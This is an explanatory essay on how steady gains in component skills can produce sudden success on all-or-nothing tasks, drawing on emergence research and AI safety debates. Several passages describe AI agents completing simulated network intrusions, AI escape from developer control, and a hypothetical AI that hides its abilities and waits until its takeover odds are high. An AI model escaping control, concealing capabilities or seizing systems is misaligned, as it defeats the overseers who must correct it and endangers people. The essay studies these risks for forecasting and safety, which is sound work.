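# Sudden dangerous ability from smoothly improving skills: error compounding, combined skills and early warning

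## Tasks that need every step, and why weak versions matter

A conjunctive task is one that fails if any of its required steps or skills fails. A long intrusion into a company's computer network is an example. The intruder has to pick a target, get malicious code into it, make the code run, keep a foothold, open a channel for sending commands, and only then go after the goal, usually data. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided this process into seven phases and called the sequence a kill chain, because a defender who blocks any one phase, even the last, stops the intrusion.

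Some of the things people fear most from advanced AI systems, such as autonomous cyberattacks and attempts to escape a developer's control, require every step to succeed. This makes it hard to give warning, because each new model might be a little better than the last at every step while the share of attempts that succeed stays close to zero for years, then climbs within a model generation or two. Researchers disagree about how often this happens, whether anyone can predict it, and how much they could learn from earlier failed attempts.

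The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated intrusions to measure AI agents. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average but never finished. Its end-to-end success rate, which gives no credit for partial completion, was therefore zero, the same as that of a model that cannot complete the first step.

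A model can have each of the abilities a conjunctive task needs (its component skills) and still be unable to do the task. Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, designed a benchmark around this gap. *CyScenarioBench* describes models that commonly do well at single jobs, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those jobs in sequence or fix their own errors.

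### The product rule

Suppose a task has n steps and an agent gets each one right with the same probability p, its per-step success rate. If the steps are independent and the agent never repairs a mistake, its chance of end-to-end success is pⁿ.

| Per-step success rate | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% |

The column for 100 steps is the one that worries people. At a per-step rate of 0.9, about one attempt in 38,000 succeeds, which in practice means that nobody ever sees a success. At 0.99 more than a third succeed. The same improvement on a task of ten steps takes success from 35% to 90%, a large gain but hardly an ability out of nowhere. A task of 32 equal steps falls in between: 3% at a per-step rate of 0.9, 30% at about 0.96, 72% at 0.99. (The steps of The Last Ones surely differ in difficulty, so this is arithmetic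 and no estimate of any model's per-step rate.)

Engineers call this rule Lusser's law. Germany's first ten V-1 missiles all failed despite high-quality parts, and Robert Lusser, a consultant on the project, worked out that the reliability of a system that needs all its components equals the product of their reliabilities (Høyland and Rausand, 1994, *A brief history of reliability*).

For language models, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the rule around and asked how long a task can get before success drops to a given rate s. The answer is

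H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at one half, H is about 7 steps when p is 0.9, 69 when it is 0.99 and 693 when it is 0.999. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the longest feasible task roughly ten times longer. A model that goes from 99% to 99.9% on a short test appears to have nearly stopped improving, but its H has grown by more than 600 steps.

Sinha and colleagues say the formula makes two simplifying assumptions, that each step has the same chance of failure, independent of the other steps, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents sometimes correct themselves, which raises their scores above what the formula predicts. Whether they fail at a constant rate, which would give each agent something like a half-life, is an empirical question. The table shows how compounding can affect a score, but it doesn't forecast any particular agent's results.

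### Many steps of one kind, or several skills at once

Tasks that need every step can be hard for two different reasons. One is length, which Sinha and colleagues tested almost in isolation, with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99, then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning first. Models that reason before they answer went much further. In a version that put the whole task into a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps.

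The other problem involves only a few factors, but they are different kinds of skill. A system that tried to escape its developer's control might need planning, persuasion (for example, to get a person to grant it access) and situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, where it is running and whether someone is testing it. If each skill independently has a 10% chance of being good enough on a given attempt, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. It rises to 12.5% when each has a 50% chance, and to 73% when each has a 90% chance. This is a steep rise, but it requires much more improvement in each skill than the 100-step case does.

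Uneven progress makes this second problem awkward. Suppose planning and situational awareness have both reached 0.95 while persuasion is at 0.02. Success is then under 2%, and improving the two strong skills further will barely raise it. If the next model reaches 0.8 on persuasion, success rises to 72%, a fortyfold increase. Someone tracking only the average of the three skills would see a much smaller rise, from 0.64 to 0.90.

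Failing at one step also hides how well a model would do at later ones. Mythos Preview failed a second AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves attacking industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the network.

### What a jump can mean

When people say that an ability "jumped", they may have any of several graphs in mind.

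On some tests, a model's success rate stays flat over a wide range of training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, and then rises sharply. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a blog post on such curves, points out that a developer may be able to predict a new model's loss (its average error in predicting text) quite precisely and still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute could not.

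Another graph plots success against underlying skill. The same post gives the analogy of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows smoothly with practice, while her chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a small range of jump heights. The product rule gives similar curves, although how steep they look depends partly on the choice of axis.

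For regulators and anyone defending a network, the most important graph shows how ability changes over calendar time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend, and AISI could not say whether they were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend.

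The same progress can look sudden on one of these graphs and smooth on another. Sinha and colleagues show that if the feasible length of task doubles at regular intervals, the per-step success rate must be rising by smaller and smaller amounts: 0.917 for a length of 8 steps, 0.958 for 16, 0.979 for 32. Task length therefore rises ever more steeply when plotted against per-step success, even though it grows at a steady exponential rate over time. Progress could also be smooth when plotted against compute but sudden over time. If a developer uses ten times as much compute for its next model, everyone outside the company sees the whole gain on release day.

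A result from later in 2026 is harder to classify. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its two successors succeeded in every run they completed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. As recently as June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a paper on a similar set of tests, had described current systems as "far from reliable end-to-end attackers".

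Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a large improvement but not a sudden jump on Irregular's end-to-end scenarios, where average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. The Zero Energy result looks more sudden, but it has caveats. Mathur reports that a setup error started both Astra models further inside the network than AISI intended, so the runs provide little evidence about the stage of breaking in. There was also no human defence team, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). And end-to-end results from three models, one at zero and two at the maximum, can't show whether ability jumped suddenly or rose steeply. AISI's failed prediction is more telling, because it shows that the people who built the test did not expect the result, whatever the true shape of the curve.

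### Why weak versions matter

Most technologies become safe through trial and error, as companies release products and engineers fix the problems that emerge. This approach is unacceptable for harms so severe that a single instance is too many, so AI developers hope to see a weak version of a dangerous behaviour first, meaning a less competent or unsuccessful instance that appears before a successful one. An agent might tell a clumsy lie that a reviewer catches, or try to escape its test environment and fail at the second step. The developer can then study how the behaviour arose, change the training, and check whether the change worked, while mistakes still do little harm.

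Network defenders have learned from failed intrusions in this way for years. Hutchins and colleagues describe one intruder's three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery of the malicious code and, when they analysed it, found a previously unknown exploit. In March the intruder used the same exploit with a new delivery method, which got past the earlier defences, but the defenders were now blocking the exploit. By June they had protection at most phases of the attack. These attacks, however, came from humans who had to keep coming back and reuse their tools to keep costs down, and the defenders were recording everything.

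For AI, the hope depends on observed results improving smoothly, which may not happen even if the underlying skills do. Suppose one model has a per-step success rate of 0.9 on the 100-step task and its successor has 0.99. An overseer who notices only completed attacks sees nothing from the first model and a success in about every third attempt from the second. An overseer who also sees failures could have tens of thousands to study from the first model for each success, provided that the model attempts the attacks and someone recognises the fragments as parts of an attack. Knowing which skills to watch also helps, but as Windows on Theory points out, people often cannot break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts until something has solved it.

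Google explicitly bases its safety plan on "approximate continuity", roughly the assumption that general ability won't make large, sudden leaps. It concedes that if AI jumped straight from chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, this would very likely cause some major problem it had failed to foresee. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the plan, strongly agrees with the three assumptions before this one but calls this one "scary as all hell".

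There are three main views about sudden improvement on conjunctive tasks, in which every step must succeed. One is that sudden rises in end-to-end success are real and will come with little warning, however steadily the component skills improve. Another is that they are largely an effect of all-or-nothing scoring, and that anyone who measures the component skills can foresee them. The third is that failed attempts will give warning anyway, because systems will try dangerous things before they are good at them. Warning from measurement and warning from failed attempts can each occur without the other. Step-by-step scores might predict an ability that no system has yet tried to use, and a failed attempt might alert people who had measured nothing.

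## The case that smooth progress yields sudden dangerous ability

The view that dangerous abilities will arrive suddenly and with little warning combines a technical claim with a safety inference. The technical claim is that steep rises in end-to-end success are real changes in what a system can do. The safety inference is that people will therefore get little useful warning before an AI system causes a catastrophe. A person can accept one without the other. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, has given one of the clearest arguments for the technical claim but rejects the safety inference.

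### Why the all-or-nothing curve matters

Barak made his argument on his blog, Windows on Theory, in response to Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who had found that many abrupt curves become smooth under a more forgiving score. He accepts their finding but doesn't think every jump is an artifact of the scoring. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require every step to be correct. A proof with one false step fails, even if the other forty are correct.

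He applies the product rule to k coins that must all come up heads, each with probability p, and then draws the curve again with the logarithm of p on the horizontal axis. This is the more telling version, because what developers can forecast is a model's loss, and loss is a logarithm. If L = −ln(p) is the loss on one coin, then

chance of k heads = e^(−kL)

For 100 coins, that is 0.03% at a loss of 0.08, 14% at 0.02 and 61% at 0.005. Anyone who knows both L and k can predict the rise exactly, but people often don't know k for a real task until something has solved it.

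Flat test scores can mislead even a model's own developers. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. One was scoring above chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning on which even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different kind of model as the remedy. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, once it was large enough, so the developers had misjudged what was missing.

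Wei and colleagues also considered whether scoring could explain the jumps. They agreed that marking only the final answer to a multi-step problem might make many small gains look like one jump, and on six tasks they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they called scoring "at best an incomplete explanation", because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to mark. They also couldn't use the loss curves to predict the size at which scores would take off. That size varied between models. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) beat chance where two models more than twice as large had not. A developer therefore can't assume that a model lacks an ability because it is smaller than the first model to show it.

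A list of the parts doesn't always help. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) examines diagrams in which an arrow from one capability to another means that the first is enough to obtain the second. Such diagrams can't represent an ability that requires two others together, so an inspector who cleared each component separately could miss it. This result concerns one way of recording capabilities and doesn't show how many dangerous abilities require such a combination.

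### Combining skills without having seen the combination

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) gives a mathematical argument that models can combine skills in ways their training data has not shown them. If so, a developer who searches the data for dangerous combinations could miss some that the model is capable of.

Their theory starts with a skill graph, which links each skill to the pieces of text that require it to understand. Each piece is between a paragraph and a few pages long. They borrow an old example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. Working out who "they" are takes pronoun resolution, a grasp of cause and effect, and some knowledge of councils and demonstrations.

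The theory measures understanding with multiple-choice questions about each text. A model's competence on a skill is its success rate on the questions for texts that use that skill. Its competence on a tuple of skills (a pair, a triple and so on) is its success rate on the questions for texts that use all of them.

To link understanding to loss, Arora and Goyal assume that a model's average error on the questions closely tracks its excess loss, the part of its prediction error that doesn't come from the inherent unpredictability of language. They call this the Cloze Sufficiency Assumption, after a type of comprehension test. They also assume that each text's k skills are drawn at random, because otherwise a model's mistakes could all fall on a few kinds of text and leave many skills unlearned. This lets them prove that, whichever texts a model gets wrong, its error rate on most skills is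 not much higher than its overall error rate.

A guarantee about single skills extends to pairs. Suppose a model fails on 5% of texts, and we join the texts at random into double texts, counting a double text as a failure if the model fails on either half. At most 10% of the double texts are failures. If each text uses k random skills, a double text uses 2k, which can be regrouped as k random pairs. The model's guaranteed competence on pairs of skills therefore matches the guaranteed competence on single skills of a model that fails on 10% of ordinary texts. More generally, if loss falls by a factor of t, the guarantee that previously held for single skills now holds for tuples of t skills.

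The argument also relies on scaling laws, which are measured trends in language-model training. Under the law that Arora and Goyal use, making both the model and its training data ten times larger cuts excess loss roughly in half. A model that is competent at single skills should then become competent at pairs after one tenfold increase, at sets of four after a second, and at sets of eight after a third. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) still cites this result, along with several papers that report models handling combinations that were not in their training data.

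In an example from Arora and Goyal, a model trained on ten billion tokens (words or parts of words) is good at single skills, and a larger one trained on ten trillion is good at most sets of eight skills. If there are 10,000 skills, there are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so the training text could have contained only a tiny share of them. A developer would therefore learn very little by searching the text for a dangerous combination.

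This supports the technical claim, but it concerns the number of new abilities more than how quickly each one arrives. With 10,000 skills there are about 50 million pairs and over 400 trillion sets of four, so each scale-up makes a huge number of combinations possible, most of which nobody would have thought to test. Competence on a particular pair, however, should improve gradually, almost as fast as competence on single skills. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually. The scale-ups are also large. Training compute grows roughly with the product of model size and data, so increasing both tenfold takes about a hundred times as much compute.

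The theory leaves out much of what a safety argument would need. It covers most tuples of skills, but a given dangerous one, such as planning combined with persuasion and situational awareness, could be among the exceptions. It concerns the comprehension of texts like those in the training data, which is very different from carrying out a plan over several days. It assumes the scaling law and doesn't predict how quickly loss will fall within a specialised area such as mathematics or science. Its results are also lower bounds, so real models could learn combinations faster.

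It also doesn't address whether a model will know when to use each skill. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that success depended heavily on recognising that a task had several parts and matching each skill to the right step. In the paper's mathematical analysis, a learner that doesn't divide such a task into steps has an error that grows in proportion to the number of steps.

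### When the learning itself is sudden

In Barak's coin example, each coin improves smoothly and only the combined result looks abrupt. But *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024) reports a case where a network learned one step of a task suddenly.

They trained networks on images divided into quarters. Two opposite corners held handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two held pictures of clothing. The right answer was the type of clothing at top right if the digits matched, and at bottom left if they differed. The network received feedback only on its final answer, with no separate signal that the digits mattered. It could score between 40% and 55% by recognising clothing and choosing between the two pictures at random.

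Small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, reached that level and then stopped improving, often for hundreds of passes through the data. When accuracy rose again, it rose abruptly and ended at about 89%. Of ten runs with standard settings that differed only in their random starting conditions, seven improved this way, after 207 passes on average.

Harsh scoring can't explain this, because the loss, which changes continuously, fell just as suddenly. Hoffmann and colleagues then looked inside a network that was stuck. Every layer held enough information to tell the digits apart, but the researchers could not find the result of comparing them. Testing whether the network could recognise digits would not have shown when it would learn to compare them.

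The researchers traced the long plateau to softmax, the function that sets how much weight a transformer gives to each part of its input. Softmax gave the weights that needed to change only a weak training signal. When the researchers normalised the function, all ten runs made the leap, after 28 passes on average. A ResNet, an older type of image network, learned both steps straight away. So the plateau came from a design choice, and two-step tasks don't produce one in every kind of network. Beyond toy images, a language model trained on Wikipedia also had a plateau and a sharp gain, and the same fix made the gain come earlier.

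Each of these jumps happened during the training of a single small model, whereas the safety question mostly concerns the difference between one finished model and the next. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained for 3,000 passes, every run jumped, so someone who saw only the finished networks would not have known about the plateau. They also did not find that larger models were consistently more or less likely to jump.

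Gradual change may also underlie a jump of this kind. Barak describes an experiment he ran with several colleagues in which a network learned parities, a task that depends on whether a count is odd or even. The network's error and loss both dropped abruptly, while the weights on the relevant features had been changing more gradually. Anyone watching those weights would have had early warning, but it's hard to pick them out without already knowing the solution.

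### From a steep curve to little warning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence (AI that far surpasses humans), argue that harm doesn't grow in proportion to progress. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming hominids didn't travel a tenth of the distance to the moon. AI systems still too weak to be dangerous may therefore never do anything clearly alarming. A disaster clear enough to serve as a warning would almost have to come from a much less capable system, and people could easily draw the wrong lesson from it.

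*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the same website, grants that progress can look smooth, since the length of task AI systems can complete has roughly followed an exponential curve. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to nuclear fission. Adding uranium smoothly raises the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, but the reaction dies out when that number is just below one and runs away when it is just above. They suggest that human intelligence may have needed many factors to each be good enough before the whole worked. This describes a conjunctive task, though they don't use that term. They also say their main argument requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses people, whether or not it crosses thresholds, and that thresholds are a reason to act sooner.

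In *takes on takeoff*, Leo Gao, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), gives a more practical list of reasons to care about discontinuities. Most of his concern is that alignment methods that worked before a jump may stop working after it. Research done beforehand may not transfer either, and its apparent success could create a false sense of security. Methods in which one AI system supervises a slightly smarter one depend on a small gap between the two. A jump also makes it harder to coordinate a slowdown and to know when the danger is near. And there may be "less/negative time" between a warning and disaster, where negative time presumably means that the disaster comes first.

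Gao thinks it is probably true that smooth changes in compute or loss can produce jumps in the results people care about, and he does not consider the point worth much argument. He considers the kind of jump more important. Someone might discover a new technique, a known technique might start to work only at large scale, or a network's internal structure might change. A system might also cross a threshold in something it could already do, with little change inside. A jump on a conjunctive task seems to be of this last kind, and Gao thinks that in such a case some safety methods would break while other properties of the system might stay the same. If so, the kind of jump Barak describes threatens alignment methods less than the other kinds do, though it could still leave people with very little time.

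The inference from steep curves to little warning is easier to assess as a list of premises:

1. Many of the most harmful things an AI system could do are conjunctive tasks. (Empirical.)
2. As component skills improve steadily, success on a conjunctive task stays near zero and then climbs steeply. (Mathematical if the steps are independent and the system can't repair its errors. Whether real systems are like this is empirical.)
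3. People can't forecast the climb, because they don't know which skills the task needs or can't measure them. (Empirical.)
4. Before the climb, systems make few failed attempts that people recognise for what they are. (Empirical.)
5. The climb takes less time than people need to notice it, understand it and respond. (Empirical.)
6. The first success does so much damage that nobody gets to learn from it and try again. (Empirical, except for human extinction, where it is true by definition.)

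If all six hold, safety measures have to work the first time they meet a system capable of catastrophe.

The most harmful tasks may not all need many skills. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that several moderate abilities can combine into effective action, and that one narrow ability can have serious consequences if the system has a powerful interface or influences a critical decision. A harm of the second kind might require only one skill, in which case the product rule has little to do with how suddenly it arrives.

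The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a steep curve to an absence of failed attempts. A system that keeps trying will mostly fail at first, so there will be no warning only if it doesn't try or hides what it is doing. One commenter on Barak's review of the book, *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, gives an example. Suppose an AI system's estimate of its chances of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will act only above some threshold. Everything looks fine until, say, day 23, when it makes a full attempt. Capability grows linearly in this example, and the attempt is sudden only because the system chose to wait. Waiting in this way requires hostile goals, patience and a good sense of its own chances, none of which follows from the mathematics of conjunctive tasks.

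Barak's review rejects this part of the argument. He expects abilities to keep growing continuously, though exponentially, and if alignment fails, he expects many accidents of increasing size long before one that could kill everyone. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he reported no very significant scheming or collusion between models so far, though he also thought that society was not ready for AI. A reply to the review, apparently from Yudkowsky, says that even if AI improves smoothly, at some level of capability a failure will kill people before they can learn from it, and methods developed below that level still have to work above it.

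All of these writers accept that underlying progress can be smooth, or at least their arguments don't depend on denying it. Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, also expects fairly continuous progress. In a comment on the same review, he said he expects it to be too fast for an AI system to take over its developer's datacentre, cause more trouble and get caught before another system takes over for good. He wrote that if he expected several incidents like that first, he would think people had several opportunities to learn how to control systems that powerful.

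## The case that the jump comes from the scoring and can be foreseen

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a more forgiving score smooths out many of the jumps in language models' abilities. Barak accepted this, but they drew a more hopeful conclusion than he did. They argued that reported jumps may come from how people mark the answers and not from any abrupt change in the models. If so, someone who tracks the right smooth quantity should be able to see a dangerous ability coming.

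They define an emergent ability as one that appears sharply as models grow, at a size nobody can tell in advance. For safety, predictability matters more than sharpness, and a very steep curve can still be predictable. In Barak's coin example, anyone who knows the number of coins can predict the curve.

### How marking can create a jump

Schaeffer and colleagues start from a scaling law. As the number of parameters N grows, a model's loss on each token falls as a power of N:

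L = (N/c)^α, where c is a constant and α is negative

The chance of getting one token right is e^(−L), which climbs smoothly towards 1 as the model improves. Suppose a task such as long addition has an answer of k tokens and earns credit only if every token is right. If errors are independent, the chance of credit is e^(−kL), the same curve Barak drew for his coins. But we could score the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to make the answer right. That number is roughly k times the error rate on one token, so it falls smoothly as the model improves.

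For a five-digit answer, with each digit as one token, the two scores look like this:

| Chance that each digit is right | All five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above, which is steady progress, but the middle column seems to start from nothing. The rise looks even more abrupt on a small test, because a model with a 0.2% success rate will usually get none of 100 questions right and so appear at zero on a graph.

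Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Scores jumped with model size when only exact answers got credit, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by edit distance. When the researchers generated many more questions, even the smallest model gave exact answers more often than chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the product rule implies.

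They couldn't run most other models with reported jumps, so they turned to published results on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. Only 4 of its 39 preferred scores showed any jumps in a hand-labelled list, and two of them accounted for over 92%. One was exact match. The other was multiple-choice grade, which gives full marks if the model rates the right option as the most likely and nothing otherwise. (The 92% would mean more alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two scores, since popular scores will collect more of everything, jumps included.)

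Multiple-choice scoring can produce a jump even on tasks with no chain of steps. A model's probability for the right option can rise gradually over several generations, but the model scores zero on the question until that probability exceeds the probability of every wrong option, and then it gets full marks. This matters because Wei and colleagues had cited classification tasks, which have no chain of steps, as evidence against the scoring explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice scoring and found that the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which depends on how much probability the model gives each option.

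They also created jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt gains. In one test, networks got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits as they grew, but seemed to gain an ability suddenly when they got credit only for recognising every digit in a set. In another, networks compressed photographs and rebuilt them. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

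This shows that a choice of score is enough to produce a jump. It doesn't show that every jump has this cause, and Schaeffer and colleagues write that nothing in the paper should suggest that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Alex Tamkin, then at Anthropic, similarly told Quanta Magazine: "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." Schaeffer and colleagues had tested arithmetic, BIG-Bench and small image networks, but Stanford HAI, their university's institute for human-centred AI, publicised the work more boldly, putting the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable" over part of its account.

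### Predicting the harsh score itself

Jason Wei, who led the earlier collection of emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. He granted that a smooth metric would be very significant if it could predict when the exact-match score would rise, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

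Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took up that challenge in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They agreed with Wei that switching to a different score doesn't explain a sudden rise in the one people care about, so they kept the harsh score and measured it far more finely. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt the same question until it succeeds once or twice or reaches a limit of about 100,000 attempts. The estimated success rate is successes divided by attempts. An ordinary test would record zero for a model that succeeds once in 50,000 tries, but PassUntil can measure the difference between that model and one that succeeds once in 5,000.

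They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the largest. Their formula for the success rate, e^(−cN^(−α)), has the same form as the one above, with c and α fitted to the task. Under this formula, each doubling of model size shrinks the negative logarithm of the success rate by the same factor, so a forecaster can plot that quantity against model size on logarithmic axes and extend a straight line.

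For one series of models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests, the researchers predicted that the largest model would succeed on 5.987% of attempts, and it succeeded on 5.990%. That error of 0.05% is the paper's headline result. Their other three predictions were off by about 2%, 3% and 19%, the last on a task of guessing films from emoji. All four are good for forecasts of success rates that are hard to detect with an ordinary test. But the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest, and none of the four rates was above 6%, so the experiment covers only the start of the rise in success rates, not the steep part.

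Hu and colleagues got this accuracy by fitting a separate curve to each problem, because an easy problem can reach its ceiling while a hard one is still near zero. For the hardest problems they had too few successes to fit a curve, so they predicted the model's loss on the correct answer and converted it into a success rate, using the relation they had measured on easier problems. Wei had asked for smooth measures that help predict harsh ones, and this is a small example.

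The method worked less well on eight tasks that ask a model to pick up an unusual pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows, and larger models gained more from each doubling than smaller ones had. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too little data to judge the shape of the curve. Hu and colleagues call the faster rise accelerated emergence. They argue that multi-step reasoning would have made success rise more slowly than their formula predicts, and suspect that larger models switch to a better internal method. They fitted a curve based on this idea after seeing the results and describe their check of it as superficial. A forecaster who extended the line from small models would have underestimated the larger ones, which is more dangerous than overestimating them.

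Repeated sampling also becomes less practical as tasks get longer. A short program takes seconds to write and test, but an attempt at The Last Ones takes far longer, and AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten attempts. An agent with a true success rate of 3% would fail all ten about three times in four, and its results would then be the same as those of an agent that could never succeed.

### A trend that failed at the last step

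The other way to see progress that final answers don't show is to score each step. Son, Ko and Choi (2025) did this in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, testing 20 models on 100 questions about Korean customs. In one question, someone says on Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to know when the holiday falls, count back two days, count forward three and convert the result to the lunar calendar. Other questions require the model to work out people's ages from how politely they address each other, and then find someone's zodiac animal.

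Models trained with less than about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that amount. Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the results at each step, leaving out the five best models, and used the lines to predict those five models' results. The predictions were accurate for every intermediate step on both kinds of question but failed at the final step. They concluded that the jump may come from errors that accumulate over the steps, and they expect that dividing the questions more finely would reveal straight trends throughout.

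Their results for each step suggest a different explanation. A judge model recorded the first step at which each answer went wrong, so the figure for a step is apparently the share of answers still correct at that point. Dividing it by the previous step's figure gives the success rate on that step alone. The final step of the calendar questions was converting a date to the lunar calendar. Qwen2.5-72B was still right on 15 of 50 questions before that step and got 2 of those 15 right. DeepSeek-V3 was still right on 20 and got 16 of those right. The stronger model reached the final step without an error only a little more often, but it was far better at the conversion.

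Errors from earlier steps can't explain that gap, because this calculation leaves out every answer that had already failed. The numbers are small, but they suggest a bottleneck skill, meaning the weakest component, which sets the rate of success. Tracking only how far the models got would have shown the two at nearly the same point. Testing calendar conversion on its own would have shown where the weaker model was stuck, but not when a better one would arrive.

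### Jumps under a gentler score

Some jumps remain under a different scoring method. Wei's example is a BIG-Bench task on converting text to and from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve bends sharply at a certain model size. In other cases, he found that several partial-credit scores rose steeply at the same point as the all-or-nothing score.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss during training instead of by size. Models with the same loss performed equally well even if one was larger and the other had seen more data, as long as they shared the same type of data and network design. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a threshold, and then performance rose, whether or not the score was continuous. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities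 in Large Language Models* (2025), these tasks included school maths problems and two broad sets of exam questions, one in English and one in Chinese.

This is the best evidence here against the view that scoring explains everything, but it only partly undermines forecasting. Loss is predictable, so once someone knows the threshold for a task, they can estimate which future model will cross it. The threshold is hard to find before any model has crossed it, though, because scores at the level of guessing don't show where it is. PassUntil doesn't help either, since Hu and colleagues designed it for tasks where a random guess never succeeds. On a question with four options, guessing alone scores 25%, which can hide the small gains of a weak model.

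A more basic objection is that the harsh score is the right one for a dangerous task. An intruder who completes 31 of 32 steps has not taken over the network, even if the attempt did some damage. Counting steps doesn't change how suddenly the danger appears. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) offers a reading of Schaeffer and colleagues that is compatible with this objection. On this reading, they argue only that if unpredictability is what makes an ability emergent, a score that restores predictability removes the emergence. They don't claim that harsh scores are wrong. Partial credit is then a forecasting tool, and its use is justified only if it predicts complete success.

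### Does a slightly worse version come first?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, makes a broader argument for foresight that doesn't depend on scores. He thinks that before an AI system can do something extraordinary, people will have seen one do something slightly less extraordinary. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he applies this to Yudkowsky's scenarios in which a system hides its abilities until it is ready to attack. He argues that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things, so training will weed out systems that hold back. He expects that by the time a system can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have publicly done something almost as impressive.

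Christiano's claim is about the order of events, and he doesn't infer from it that there will be plenty of time. In the same essay he agrees with Yudkowsky that there may be no clear alarm, that the step from weak to very strong systems could be short, and that a takeover could look like an abrupt coup.

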